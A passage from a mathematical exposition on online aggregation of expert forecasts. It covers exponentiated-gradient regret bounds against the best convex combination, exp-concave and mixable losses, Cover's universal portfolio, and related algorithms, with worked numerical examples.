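| 20 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.667 | 0.000 |

The weight on A tends to 2/3, where the combined forecast equals the outcome, so the slope of the loss and both experts' linear losses are zero. Below 2/3 the forecast is too low and each update moves weight to A, but if the weight overshot, the forecast would be too high and the next update would move weight back to B. The total loss levels off at about 0.36 however long the sequence runs, compared with 91.6 for EWA after 100 rounds.

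With real data no combination is perfect, and the slope is almost never exactly zero. But the update still follows the condition under which a poor expert earns weight in the oracle combination. Write $e_t=\hat y_t-y_t$ for the combined error and $e_{k,t}$ for expert $k$'s error. Under squared loss, expert $k$'s linear loss exceeds the weighted average of all the linear losses by

$$2e_t\,(x_{k,t}-\hat y_t) = 2\,(e_t\,e_{k,t}-e_t^2).$$

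An expert can gain weight in a round only if this quantity is negative, which means $e_t e_{k,t}<e_t^2$. If $e_t$ is the error of a fixed combination, summing this inequality over the record gives the earlier condition. The algorithm applies the inequality one round at a time, using weights that change between rounds.

The trick does not require a smooth loss. The absolute loss $|\hat y-y|$ has a kink at $\hat y=y$, but Pfitzner and colleagues point out that a subgradient works just as well there. A subgradient is the slope of any line that touches the curve at the kink and never goes above it. *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* (2020) uses the trick with subgradients to compete with the best constant convex combination in mean absolute error.

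With this loss, the slope is 1 when the combined forecast is too high and −1 when it is too low, so the steps no longer shrink near the target. In the A/B example with $\eta=0.1$, the weight on A goes 0.500, 0.574, 0.646, 0.711 and then alternates between the last two values indefinitely. The average loss stays at about 0.10 per round. A smaller learning rate makes the oscillation smaller, but the weight takes longer to get near 2/3.

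### Proof of the bound

The guarantee uses a measure of how far one weight vector is from another. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of $q$ from $w$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,w) = \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{w_i},$$

where terms with $q_i=0$ count as zero. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=w$. Measured from uniform weights, it is largest when $q$ puts everything on one expert, and it then equals $\ln N$. With ten experts that maximum is 2.30. Equal weights on five of the ten are only $\ln 2 = 0.69$ away from uniform.

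Relative entropy also explains the form of the update. Kivinen and Warmuth describe two aims that pull against each other: new weights should stay close to the old ones, to preserve what the algorithm has learned, and they should also do better on the round just seen. The weights that minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(w,w_t) + \eta\sum_i w_i\,g_{i,t}$$

over the simplex are exactly the exponentiated gradient weights. A larger $\eta$ gives more importance to the latest round.

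Suppose now that the loss is convex in the forecast and that every linear loss $g_{i,t}$ lies between $-M$ and $M$. The initial weights $w_1$ may be any positive weights that sum to one. Then for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and for every constant weight vector $q$ in the simplex,

$$L_T - L_T(q) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,w_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta M^2T}{2}.$$

The proof has four steps. It begins with convexity. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so for any $q$

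$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(q) \;\le\; \sum_i (w_{i,t}-q_i)\,g_{i,t}.$$

The right-hand side is the regret measured in linear losses. If its sum over all rounds is small, the real regret is small too.

The second step follows the weights before rescaling. Let $v_{i,1}=w_{i,1}$ and $v_{i,t+1}=v_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{i,t}}$, and let $W_t=\sum_i v_{i,t}$ be the total. Then $W_1=1$ and $w_{i,t}=v_{i,t}/W_t$, so the logarithm of the total changes in each round by

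$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{i,t}}.$$

The third step limits this change from above. Hoeffding's lemma says that for a random quantity $X$ between $a$ and $b$, and any number $s$,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{sX} \;\le\; s\,\mathbb{E}X + \frac{s^2(b-a)^2}{8}.$$

Let $X$ take the value $g_{i,t}$ with probability $w_{i,t}$, and let $s=-\eta$. The interval from $-M$ to $M$ has width $2M$, so each round changes $\ln W_t$ by at most $-\eta\sum_i w_{i,t}g_{i,t} + \eta^2M^2/2$. Adding up all rounds gives

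$$\ln W_{T+1} \;\le\; -\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i w_{i,t}\,g_{i,t} + \frac{\eta^2M^2T}{2}.$$

So if the algorithm has had large linear losses, the total weight must have become small.

The last step shows that the total weight cannot become too small if some constant combination did well. Write $G_i=\sum_t g_{i,t}$ for expert $i$'s total linear loss, so that $W_{T+1}=\sum_i w_{i,1}e^{-\eta G_i}$. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. With the weights $q_i$ this gives

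$$\ln W_{T+1} \;\ge\; \sum_{i:\,q_i>0} q_i\ln\frac{w_{i,1}e^{-\eta G_i}}{q_i} = -\eta\sum_i q_iG_i - \mathrm{KL}(q,w_1).$$

Combining the two limits on $\ln W_{T+1}$ and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i (w_{i,t}-q_i)\,g_{i,t} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,w_1)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta M^2T}{2},$$

and the convexity inequality turns this into the stated bound on $L_T-L_T(q)$.

No step requires an assumption about how the outcomes arise. The algorithm does not use $q$, which appears only in the analysis. The inequality holds for every $q$, including the oracle combination.

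Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the EWA bound in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by the same argument about the total weight, with two differences. Their losses lie between 0 and 1, so the interval in Hoeffding's lemma is narrower. They use convexity only to bound the combined forecast's loss by the weighted average of the experts' losses, so their result compares the algorithm only with single experts.

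### The two terms and the learning rate

The first term of the bound is the cost of moving from the initial weights to $q$, and the second is the cost of reacting to each round. A high learning rate reduces the first and raises the second. With uniform initial weights, $\mathrm{KL}(q,w_1)\le\ln N$ for every $q$. The learning rate $\eta=\frac1M\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ then balances the two terms, and

$$L_T-\min_{q\in\Delta}L_T(q) \;\le\; M\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

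In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine and colleagues prove a version that also covers experts who forecast only in some rounds. Doubling or halving the learning rate $\eta$ from its best value raises the bound by only a quarter. A forecaster rarely knows $T$ and $M$ in advance, but can tune $\eta$ without them.

The second term reflects loss that the algorithm can actually incur, as well as caution in the proof. In the A/B example with absolute loss, the two experts' linear losses always differ by 3, so Hoeffding's lemma allows a loss of $0.1\cdot 9/8 = 0.11$ per round. The actual loss is 0.10 per round as the weight swings back and forth around 2/3.

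The relative-entropy form also shows what a forecaster gains or risks by starting from unequal weights. Suppose a forecaster with ten experts gives one trusted expert an initial weight of 0.5 and splits the rest equally. If the best $q$ puts all its weight on that expert, the relative entropy is $\ln 2=0.69$, compared with 2.30 under equal starting weights. If the best $q$ puts all its weight on one of the other nine, it is $\ln 18=2.89$. A wrong guess increases the relative entropy fairly little because it grows only logarithmically as the best expert's starting weight shrinks, as long as no expert starts with a weight close to zero.

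### How large is the guaranteed regret?

Let the forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, with squared loss. Then $2(\hat y_t-y_t)x_{i,t}$ lies between −2 and 2, so $M=2$. For ten experts the guarantees are:

| | $T=1{,}000$ | $T=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for the gradient trick | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| Bound on regret against the oracle combination | 136 | 429 |
| The same bound per round | 0.136 | 0.043 |
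| EWA's bound on regret against the best expert | 34 | 107 |

The worst-case regret bound for competing with every mixture is therefore four times the bound for competing with single experts. The calculation above allows the experts' linear losses to differ by up to 4, but they differ by at most 2 because all experts share the same slope in a given round. Using 2 in Hoeffding's lemma and doubling the learning rate halves the bounds to 68 and 215.

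Even so, the guarantee is weak on short records. If the oracle combination has an average squared loss of 0.02 (a typical error of about 0.14), the bound of 136 guarantees only that the algorithm's average loss after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.156 (a typical error of 0.39). By comparison, a forecaster who always says 0.5 never loses more than 0.25 per round. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 per round takes about 184,000 rounds, which is 21 years of hourly forecasts, or 46,000 rounds with the tighter calculation.

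Actual regret can be far smaller than the general bound. In the A/B example with squared loss, the linear losses could reach 8, so even with the best learning rate the bound is 94 after 100 rounds. The algorithm's regret is 0.36. Kivinen and Warmuth analyze squared loss separately and derive a bound that depends on the benchmark's own loss and the spread of the experts' forecasts. In this run, where the benchmark's loss is zero, their bound limits the total loss to 0.57 for any number of rounds. Such faster rates depend on the curvature of the loss, which the general proof does not use.

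The general bound does not cover the log loss, because the slope of the log loss has no upper limit. If the combined forecast gives the actual outcome a probability close to zero, the linear loss is very large. Li and colleagues note that the slope remains unbounded even when the weights are confined to the simplex.

### Why linear losses make the best expert and the best mixture the same target

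When losses are linear, the total loss of constant weights $q$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i q_i\,g_{i,t} = \sum_i q_i\,G_i.$$

A mixture's total is a weighted average of the $N$ totals $G_1,\dots,G_N$, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. The best mixture is therefore a single expert, and an algorithm that has low regret against each expert also has low regret against every mixture.

This was a drawback when averaging the experts' real losses, but it is useful in the gradient trick. The algorithm solves the easier problem of competing with $N$ experts under linear losses, and the convexity inequality extends the result to all mixtures under the real loss.

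An algorithm designed to track the best expert can end up at a mixture because the linear losses depend on the algorithm's own forecasts. In the A/B run with squared loss, A's total linear loss tends to −2.3 and B's to 4.6, so the algorithm shifts weight towards A. But as the combined forecast approaches the outcome, the slope of the loss approaches zero, so A stops gaining on B and its weight settles at 2/3.

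This run also illustrates the convexity inequality, by which the real regret is at most the linear regret. The algorithm's total linear loss is 0.73 and the oracle combination's is zero, so the linear regret is 0.73. The real regret is half of that, 0.36, because the tangent drops further than the squared loss curve on the way to the minimum.

EWA and the gradient trick produce identical weights when the outcome $y$ is 0 or 1, the forecast is a probability $p$ and the loss is $|p-y|$, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi observe. The loss is then linear in $p$, so an expert's own loss and its linear loss differ only by an amount that is the same for all experts, which cancels when the weights are normalized. The trick gives no advantage in this common case, since no constant mixture can beat the best expert.

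### Other updates

The argument also works for algorithms other than exponential weights. *Online Learning Lecture Notes* (Gaillard, 2023) states the gradient trick as a theorem: any algorithm with a regret bound for linear losses has the same bound for convex losses when it is run on their gradients. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) relies on the same reduction and develops its algorithms for linear losses only.

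One of those algorithms is ML-Poly, the method used in the French electricity experiment with 133 experts. It tracks its regret against each expert and sets that expert's next weight in proportion to the regret times the expert's learning rate. An expert that has done worse than ML-Poly so far has negative regret and gets no weight until its regret turns positive. Exponential weights, by contrast, never reduces an expert's weight to exactly zero.

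The worst-case regret bound for such polynomial weights grows faster with the number of experts than the bound for EWA. For the simplest version, with weights proportional to positive regret and losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound of $\sqrt{TN}$. With 133 experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 365, compared with 49 for EWA. But a worst-case ranking is weak evidence of how methods perform on ordinary data, and ML-Poly remains popular in practice.

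A more familiar alternative is gradient descent, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights instead of multiplying them by an exponential of the gradient. Kivinen and Warmuth compare it with a version of their own algorithm that allows negative weights. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ inputs each have a true weight of 1, the rest are irrelevant, every input is 1 or −1 and the outcomes contain no noise. The bound on total squared loss is then $kN$ for gradient descent and $2k^2\ln(2N)$ for the exponentiated version. With three relevant inputs out of 1,000, the bounds are 3,000 and 137. When nearly all inputs matter equally, gradient descent can have the better bound. In their experiments on artificial data, gradient descent needed roughly as many examples as there were inputs to find accurate weights, even when almost all the inputs were irrelevant.

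The version with negative weights can also learn weights outside the simplex. For a chosen number $U$, it replaces each forecast $x_i$ with two forecasts, $Ux_i$ and $-Ux_i$, and runs the algorithm on the resulting $2N$ experts. Convex combinations of these experts cover every set of weights on the original experts whose absolute values add up to at most $U$. In the earlier example with constant forecasts of 1 and 2 and an outcome of 0, $U=3$ is enough to include the perfect weights of 2 and −1. However, the linear losses can then be much larger, and the regret bound grows with them.

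## How small can the worst-case regret be?

The gradient trick guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ against the oracle combination for any convex loss with bounded slopes, and for some of these losses no algorithm can do better. For squared loss, log loss and the CRPS, the curvature of the loss allows regret logarithmic in $T$, but the bound then grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

### The coin-flip barrier

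Suppose the loss is the absolute loss, and an adversary sets each outcome and each expert's forecast to 0 or 1 by separate fair coin tosses. A forecaster who states $p$ loses $p$ or $1-p$ with equal probability, so any algorithm has an expected loss of 1/2 per round and $T/2$ over $T$ rounds.

Each expert also expects to lose $T/2$, but the experts' totals vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $\sqrt T/2$. When $N$ and $T$ are large, the luckiest of $N$ experts ends up about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean, with a loss near

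$$\frac T2 - \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The expected regret is therefore about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, which equals EWA's upper bound for losses between 0 and 1. An algorithm's worst-case regret is at least its average regret, so every algorithm has some sequence on which its regret is this large. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest expert's loss is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected regret is 24, compared with an upper bound of 34. Dhanuka and colleagues credit lower bounds of order $\sqrt T$ to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' *How to Use Expert Advice*.

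The barrier also applies when the benchmark is the oracle combination, because under absolute loss with outcomes of 0 and 1 no constant mixture beats the best expert. It does not depend on an opponent who reacts to the forecasts. The coins behave the same way in every round, so assuming independent and identically distributed data would not remove the barrier.

### Why curvature helps

Suppose there are two experts, one always forecasting 0 and the other always 1, and the outcomes are $T$ fair coin tosses, $K$ of which are ones. A forecaster who always states 0.5 has regret $|K-T/2|$ under absolute loss. This averages about $0.4\sqrt T$, which is 4 after 100 rounds and 40 after 10,000.

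Under squared loss the same forecaster loses $T/4$. The oracle combination puts weight $K/T$ on the second expert and loses $K(T-K)/T$. The regret is

$$\frac T4 - \frac{K(T-K)}{T} = \frac{(K-T/2)^2}{T},$$

and its average is exactly 1/4 for every $T$. The oracle's advantage in hindsight is now tiny, because its weight is close to 1/2 and the squared loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

Always forecasting 0.5 does badly on a biased coin, so an algorithm still has to learn the weights. After $t$ noisy rounds, its weights are typically off by about $1/\sqrt t$. If the loss rises linearly from its minimum, an error of that size adds about $1/\sqrt t$ to the loss, for a total of 199 over 10,000 rounds. If the loss rises like a parabola, the error adds about $1/t$, for a total of 9.8. The general bound for the gradient trick does not depend on which of these shapes the loss has.

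### Exp-concave and mixable losses

Two conditions describe how much curvature is enough. A loss is $\eta$-exp-concave if, for every outcome $y$, the function

$$x \mapsto e^{-\eta\,\ell(x,y)}$$

is concave in the forecast $x$. For a smooth loss this means $\ell'' \ge \eta\,(\ell')^2$, so the loss must curve strongly wherever it is steep. Concavity then gives a stronger inequality than ordinary convexity. For any convex weights $w_i$ and combined forecast $\hat y=\sum_i w_ix_i$,

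$$\ell(\hat y,y) \le -\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_i,y)}.$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the experts' losses that gives extra weight to the small ones. It never exceeds the ordinary weighted average.

Mixability relaxes the condition. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if, for any forecasts and weights, some forecast $x^*$ satisfies this inequality for every possible outcome, even if the weighted average does not. For squared loss with outcomes 0 and 1, $\eta=2$ works, and one suitable forecast is

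$$x^* = \frac12 + \frac14\ln\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-2(1-x_i)^2}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-2x_i^2}}.$$

Suppose an expert with weight 0.8 forecasts 0 and another with weight 0.2 forecasts 1. The inequality limits the loss to 0.095 if the outcome is 0 and to 0.588 if it is 1. The weighted average, 0.2, would lose 0.64 if the outcome is 1, which exceeds the limit. The formula gives 0.253, which would lose 0.064 if the outcome is 0 and 0.558 if it is 1, both within the limits.

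The largest values of $\eta$ depend on the loss and on the range $[a,b]$ of forecasts and outcomes:

| Loss | Exp-concave with $\eta$ up to | Mixable with $\eta$ up to |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | none | none |
| Squared | $1/(2(b-a)^2)$ | $2/(b-a)^2$ |
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | $1/(2(b-a))$ | $2/(b-a)$ |

With these values of $\eta$, EWA's learning rate does not need to shrink as $T$ grows. Multiplying the inequality over all rounds gives regret of at most $\ln N/\eta$ against the best expert, for any $T$. For ten experts and squared loss on a range of 1, the bound is 4.6 with the weighted average and 1.15 with the better forecast $x^*$, compared with 34 after 1,000 rounds under the general bound. For log loss, *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2020) gives $\ln N$ as the order of the smallest possible worst-case regret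 against $N$ experts.

These constant bounds do not yet cover the oracle combination, which is generally not one of the $N$ experts.

### Exponential weights on every point of the simplex

The solution is to treat each weight vector $q$ in the simplex as an expert of its own, with forecast $\sum_i q_ix_{i,t}$. There are infinitely many of them, so sums become integrals. Let $\mu$ be the uniform probability distribution on the simplex. In round $t$ the algorithm gives $q$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(q)}$ and issues the weighted average of all the mixtures' forecasts. This is again a convex combination of the original experts, with weights

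$$w_t = \frac{\int_\Delta q\,e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(q)}\,d\mu(q)}{\int_\Delta e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(q)}\,d\mu(q)}.$$

If the loss is $\eta$-exp-concave, multiplying the inequality over the rounds gives

$$L_T \le -\frac1\eta\ln\int_\Delta e^{-\eta L_T(q)}\,d\mu(q).$$

The integral is large enough for a useful bound if many weight vectors do nearly as well as the oracle combination $q^*$. To find such vectors, choose a small $\varepsilon$ and move from $q^*$ a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards any point $p$ of the simplex:

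$$q=(1-\varepsilon)q^*+\varepsilon p.$$

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and $M$. By convexity, each round's loss rises by at most $\varepsilon M$, so $L_T(q)\le L_T(q^*)+\varepsilon MT$. As $p$ varies, the points $q$ fill a copy of the simplex shrunk by the factor $\varepsilon$. The simplex has $N-1$ dimensions, so the copy takes up a share $\varepsilon^{N-1}$ of its volume. Counting only these points in the integral leaves

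$$L_T-L_T(q^*) \le \frac{N-1}{\eta}\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\varepsilon MT.$$

With $\varepsilon=1/T$, the bound is $\frac{N-1}{\eta}\ln T+M$. A smaller copy would contain mixtures closer to the oracle, but fewer of them. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ improves the bound slightly, to

$$\frac{N-1}{\eta}\Big(1+\ln\frac{\eta MT}{N-1}\Big),$$

provided $\eta MT\ge N-1$.

For squared loss with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, $\eta=1/2$ and $M=1$. The table compares this bound with the tighter version of the gradient-trick bound:

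| Number of experts | Gradient trick, $T=1{,}000$ | Whole simplex, $T=1{,}000$ | Gradient trick, $T=10{,}000$ | Whole simplex, $T=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57 | 47 | 179 | 65 |
| 10 | 68 | 90 | 215 | 132 |
| 100 | 96 | 519 | 303 | 975 |

A logarithmic rate in $T$ is therefore no advantage when there are many experts and few rounds. With 100 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound of 519 is useless because always forecasting 0.5 loses at most 250.

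The derivation also uses a pessimistic bound on how fast losses rise near the oracle. If the slope of the total loss is zero at $q^*$, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from $q^*$. Points within about $1/\sqrt T$ of the oracle, rather than only those within $1/T$, then have little extra loss, and the leading term halves. The slope may not be zero when the oracle lies on the edge of the simplex, which happens whenever some expert gets no weight.

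### Log loss and Cover's universal portfolio

The best-known example of this method is the universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991 to divide money among $N$ assets without a statistical model of prices. Its benchmark is the best constant rebalanced portfolio, which restores the same proportions at the start of each period.

Let $p_{i,t}$ be the factor by which asset $i$ multiplies an investor's money in period $t$. One unit of money invested with constant proportions $q$ grows to

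$$S_T(q)=\prod_{t=1}^T\sum_i q_i\,p_{i,t}.$$

If $p_{i,t}$ is instead the probability that expert $i$ gave to the actual outcome, $S_T(q)$ is the product of the combined probabilities, and $-\ln S_T(q)$ is the total log loss. The two problems are mathematically the same, except that probabilities cannot exceed one.

Cover's algorithm in effect splits the starting money evenly over all constant portfolios and lets each share grow, so its final wealth is the average of $S_T(q)$ over the simplex. The algorithm is the exponential-weights method with $\eta=1$. The exp-concavity inequality holds with equality because $e^{-\ell}$ is the combined probability.

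The volume argument now works without any cap on the loss. If $q=(1-\varepsilon)q^*+\varepsilon p$, each factor in the product is at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the oracle's factor, so $S_T(q)\ge(1-\varepsilon)^T S_T(q^*)$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/(T+1)$ keeps $S_T(q)$ above $S_T(q^*)/e$, and the regret is at most $(N-1)\ln(T+1)+1$. The argument requires only that at least one expert gives the actual outcome a positive probability in each round.

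A different starting distribution halves the leading term. Take two experts, one certain of "yes" in every round and one certain of "no". If $K$ of the first $t-1$ outcomes were "yes", the uniform starting distribution leads to a weight of $(K+1)/(t+1)$ on the "yes" expert. A starting density proportional to $1/\sqrt{q_1q_2}$, which favours the edges of the simplex, leads to $(K+\frac12)/t$. Their regrets after 100 rounds are:

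| Outcomes | Uniform start | Start favouring the edges |
|---|---|---|
| 50 yes, 50 no | 2.08 | 2.53 |
| 100 yes | 4.62 | 2.88 |

The uniform start does worst when the oracle lies at a corner, where fewer of the nearby weight vectors are inside the simplex. Moving some starting weight to the edges evens out the two cases. For $N$ experts, Cover and Erik Ordentlich proved in 1996 that the corresponding density guarantees

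$$L_T-\min_{q\in\Delta}L_T(q) \le \frac{N-1}{2}\ln(T+1)+\ln 2.$$

With five experts, this is 14.5 after 1,000 rounds and 19.1 after 10,000. No algorithm's worst-case regret can have a leading term smaller than $\frac{N-1}{2}\ln T$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), studying online portfolio selection, give $N\log T$ as the optimal order and attribute the lower bound to Ordentlich and Cover (1998).

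### What the fast rate costs to compute

The universal portfolio requires an integral over $N-1$ dimensions in every round. Approximating the integral on a grid is practical only for very few experts, because weights in steps of 0.01 give 5,151 combinations for three experts and about 4.3 trillion for ten. Random sampling methods run in polynomial time, but *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) describes them as unsuitable in practice when $N$ is large.

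A cheaper method, the online Newton step, uses curvature without an integral. Let $g_t$ be the vector of linear losses from the gradient trick. When the loss is exp-concave and its gradients are bounded, there is a constant $\gamma>0$ such that

$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(q) \le g_t^\top(w_t-q)-\frac\gamma2\big(g_t^\top(w_t-q)\big)^2.$$

The proof for the gradient trick used only the first term on the right. The second term offsets part of the cost of reacting to each round. To exploit it, the online Newton step stores a matrix $A_t=A_{t-1}+g_tg_t^\top$, starting from a small multiple of the identity matrix, and computes

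$$v_t=w_t-\frac1\gamma A_t^{-1}g_t.$$

It then moves to the point of the simplex closest to $v_t$ in the distance defined by $A_t$. The matrix records the directions in which past gradients were large, and the algorithm takes smaller steps in those directions.

If $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, the regret is of order $NG\log T$. Zhang and colleagues give the computing time as order $N^3$ per round. Orseau and colleagues point out that updating the matrix alone takes order $N^2$ time, so the total cannot fall to order $N$ without a simplification that weakens the guarantee. With a few dozen experts, either amount of computation is small for a modern computer.

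Squared loss on a bounded range satisfies the gradient condition, but log loss does not. For log loss, the linear losses are $-p_{i,t}/\hat p_t$, where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability expert $i$ gave to the actual outcome and $\hat p_t$ is the combined probability of that outcome.

This causes trouble for exponentiated gradient. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.001 and gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, while expert B has the remaining weight and gives that outcome a probability of 0.001. The combined probability is 0.0019, so A's linear loss is −474. With $\eta=0.1$, a single update reduces B's weight to about $3\times10^{-18}$. If the next outcome is one that B considers nearly certain and A considers impossible, the loss in that round is about 40. Orseau and colleagues prove that the regret of exponentiated gradient can grow almost in proportion to $T$ in such conditions, and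 that ordinary gradient descent has the same weakness.

Their own algorithm, Soft-Bayes, replaces the exponential by a straight line:

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\Big(1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{p_{i,t}}{\hat p_t}\Big).$$

No weight can rise by more than $\eta$ in a round. In the example, A's weight goes from 0.001 to 0.048. With $\eta=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule, which keeps regret low against the best single expert but not against mixtures. With smaller values the weights change more slowly, so the rule doesn't settle too quickly on one expert. The computation per round is proportional to $N$, but the regret bound is again of order $\sqrt{NT\log N}$.

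Two recent algorithms, VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS, keep the regret logarithmic in $T$, or a power of the logarithm, without assuming bounded gradients. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the best current trade-offs between regret and computation. VB-FTRL minimises the total past loss plus a penalty that keeps the weights away from the edges of the simplex. AdaMix+DONS builds on a damped form of the online Newton step.

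| Method for log loss | Order of regret | Order of cost per round | Needs bounded gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | $N\log T$ | polynomial, by sampling | no |
| VB-FTRL | $N\log T$ | $N^2T$ | no |
| AdaMix+DONS | $N^2\log^5T$ | $N^3\log^2T$ | no |
| Soft-Bayes | $\sqrt{NT\log N}$ | $N$ | no |
| Online Newton step | $NG\log T$ | $N^3$ | yes |
| Exponentiated gradient | $G\sqrt{T\log N}$ | $N$ | yes |

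For records of ordinary length, VB-FTRL looks better than AdaMix+DONS. With five experts and 10,000 rounds, the computation factor for each VB-FTRL update, $N^2T$, is 250,000, which is modest. The corresponding factor for AdaMix+DONS is only about 10,600, but the factor in its regret bound, $N^2\ln^5T$, is 1.7 million, far more than the number of rounds. These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out the constants in the bounds. The comparison changes on very long records, because each VB-FTRL update takes more computation as $T$ grows.

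### A logarithmic bound for the CRPS

In June 2026, Dhanuka and colleagues extended the whole-simplex method to forecasts of full distributions. For outcomes in a known interval $[a,b]$, they prove that their algorithm, VT-MOS, satisfies

$$L_T-\min_{q\in\Delta}L_T(q) \le \frac{(b-a)(N-1)}{2}\ln T+C,$$

where $C$ depends on $a$, $b$ and $N$ but not on $T$.

Since the CRPS is a Brier score integrated over all thresholds $z$, VT-MOS applies the formula for $x^*$ separately at every $z$. It replaces each expert's forecast with a mixture's probability $\sum_iq_iF_{i,t}(z)$, and the sums with integrals over the simplex. The resulting distribution is not a weighted average of the experts' distributions. VT-MOS must use the same weights on the mixtures at every threshold, which lowers the usable $\eta$ from 2 to $2/(b-a)$.

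With $1/\eta=(b-a)/2$ and losses of at most $b-a$, the volume argument with the shrunken copy of the simplex gives the same leading term and shows that $C=b-a$ is enough. A forecaster who prefers a plain weighted average of the distributions because it is easier to interpret can use exp-concavity instead, but the leading term is then four times as large.

The bound is still weak for temperature. With five experts and temperatures between −40 and 50 °C, its leading term is $180\ln T$. Over two years of daily forecasts (about 730 rounds), this gives a regret bound of 1.6 °C per round, while the system's actual average CRPS over India was about 0.5 °C.

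The bound is also not always tight. For two experts on $[0,1]$, one certain of 0 and the other of 1, it grows like $\frac12\ln T$, while Dhanuka and colleagues cite an optimal rate of $\frac14\ln T$ from Yoav Freund's 1996 work. They attribute the factor of two to the slope of the total loss at the oracle, which is always zero in Freund's case but can be nonzero in general.

A more practical limitation is that the theorem assumes exact integration over the simplex, while the implementation draws a finite set of weight vectors at random and reuses it in every round. Over 90 rounds, its forecasts typically differed from those of a reference run with 32,000 samples by 0.023 with 100 samples and by 0.011 with 4,000, so 40 times the computation only halved the error.

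A fixed sample also changes the guarantee, because the algorithm then competes with the best sampled mixture rather than the best of all mixtures. With five experts and 4,000 samples, a shrunken copy around the oracle typically needs $\varepsilon\approx4{,}000^{-1/4}=0.13$ to contain one sample. If that sample loses slightly more than the oracle in every round, regret eventually grows in proportion to $T$. Drawing new samples near the best ones would reduce this problem. The printed algorithm also multiplies past losses by 2 rather than $2/(b-a)$, which matches the theorem only if the temperatures are first rescaled to an interval of length one.

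### Squared loss with few or many experts

For squared loss, Gerchinovitz and Yu (2011), in *Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on ℓ1-balls*, studied how the best possible worst-case regret depends on both $N$ and $T$. They allow negative weights and limit only the sum of the absolute values, $\sum_i|q_i|\le U$. Forecasts lie between $-X$ and $X$ and outcomes between $-Y$ and $Y$. The smallest guaranteed regret is then at most the smaller of

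$$3UXY\sqrt{2T\ln(2N)} \quad\text{and}\quad 32NY^2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt T\,UX}{NY}\Big)+NY^2.$$

Set $U=1$ and let forecasts and outcomes share the range from −1 to 1. The growth of the best possible regret changes near

$$N=\frac{\sqrt T}{2}.$$

Worst-case regret grows like $\ln T$ when there are few experts and roughly like $\sqrt T$ when there are many. The change comes at about 16 experts for $T=1{,}000$ and 50 for $T=10{,}000$.

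The constants matter as well. For $N=5$ the two bounds are:

| | $T=1{,}000$ | $T=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound | 204 | 644 |
| Logarithmic bound | 324 | 492 |

By the formula, five experts count as few once $T$ exceeds 100. But the logarithmic bound has a large constant, 32, so it becomes the smaller bound only after about 4,500 rounds. That is more than 12 years of daily forecasts, or about six months of hourly ones.

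Every vector in the simplex satisfies $\sum_i|q_i|\le1$, so these upper bounds also hold against the oracle combination. Restricting the benchmark to the simplex allows a smaller bound. On the same range of −1 to 1, the whole-simplex method has $\eta=1/8$ and $M=4$, and its regret bound for five experts is 187 after 1,000 rounds and 260 after 10,000.

When there are many experts, the volume of the simplex is no longer a good measure of how hard the learning problem is. Gerchinovitz and Yu instead use an approximation argument, which is simplest for convex weights. If we draw $m$ experts at random, with the oracle's weights as the probabilities, and average their forecasts equally, the expected squared loss exceeds the oracle's by at most $1/m$ per round, because the variance of an average falls like $1/m$. So at least one equal average of $m$ experts (counting repeats) has a total loss at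 most $T/m$ above the oracle's.

The number of such averages is finite, so exponential weights can compete with the best of them at a cost proportional to the logarithm of their number, which is roughly $m\ln(1+N/m)$. Choosing $m$ near $\sqrt T$ balances the two costs and gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\ln\Big(1+\frac{N}{\sqrt T}\Big)}.$$

This algorithm is useful for the proof but impractical to run, because it tracks about $N^{\sqrt T}$ combinations, or around $10^{63}$ for 100 experts and 1,000 rounds. Exponentiated gradient needs far less computation, and its bound is larger by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

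### Lower bounds for convex weights

Gerchinovitz and Yu also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. The simplex is a smaller class of benchmarks and needs a separate proof, because an algorithm might have high regret against signed weights but low regret against convex weights.

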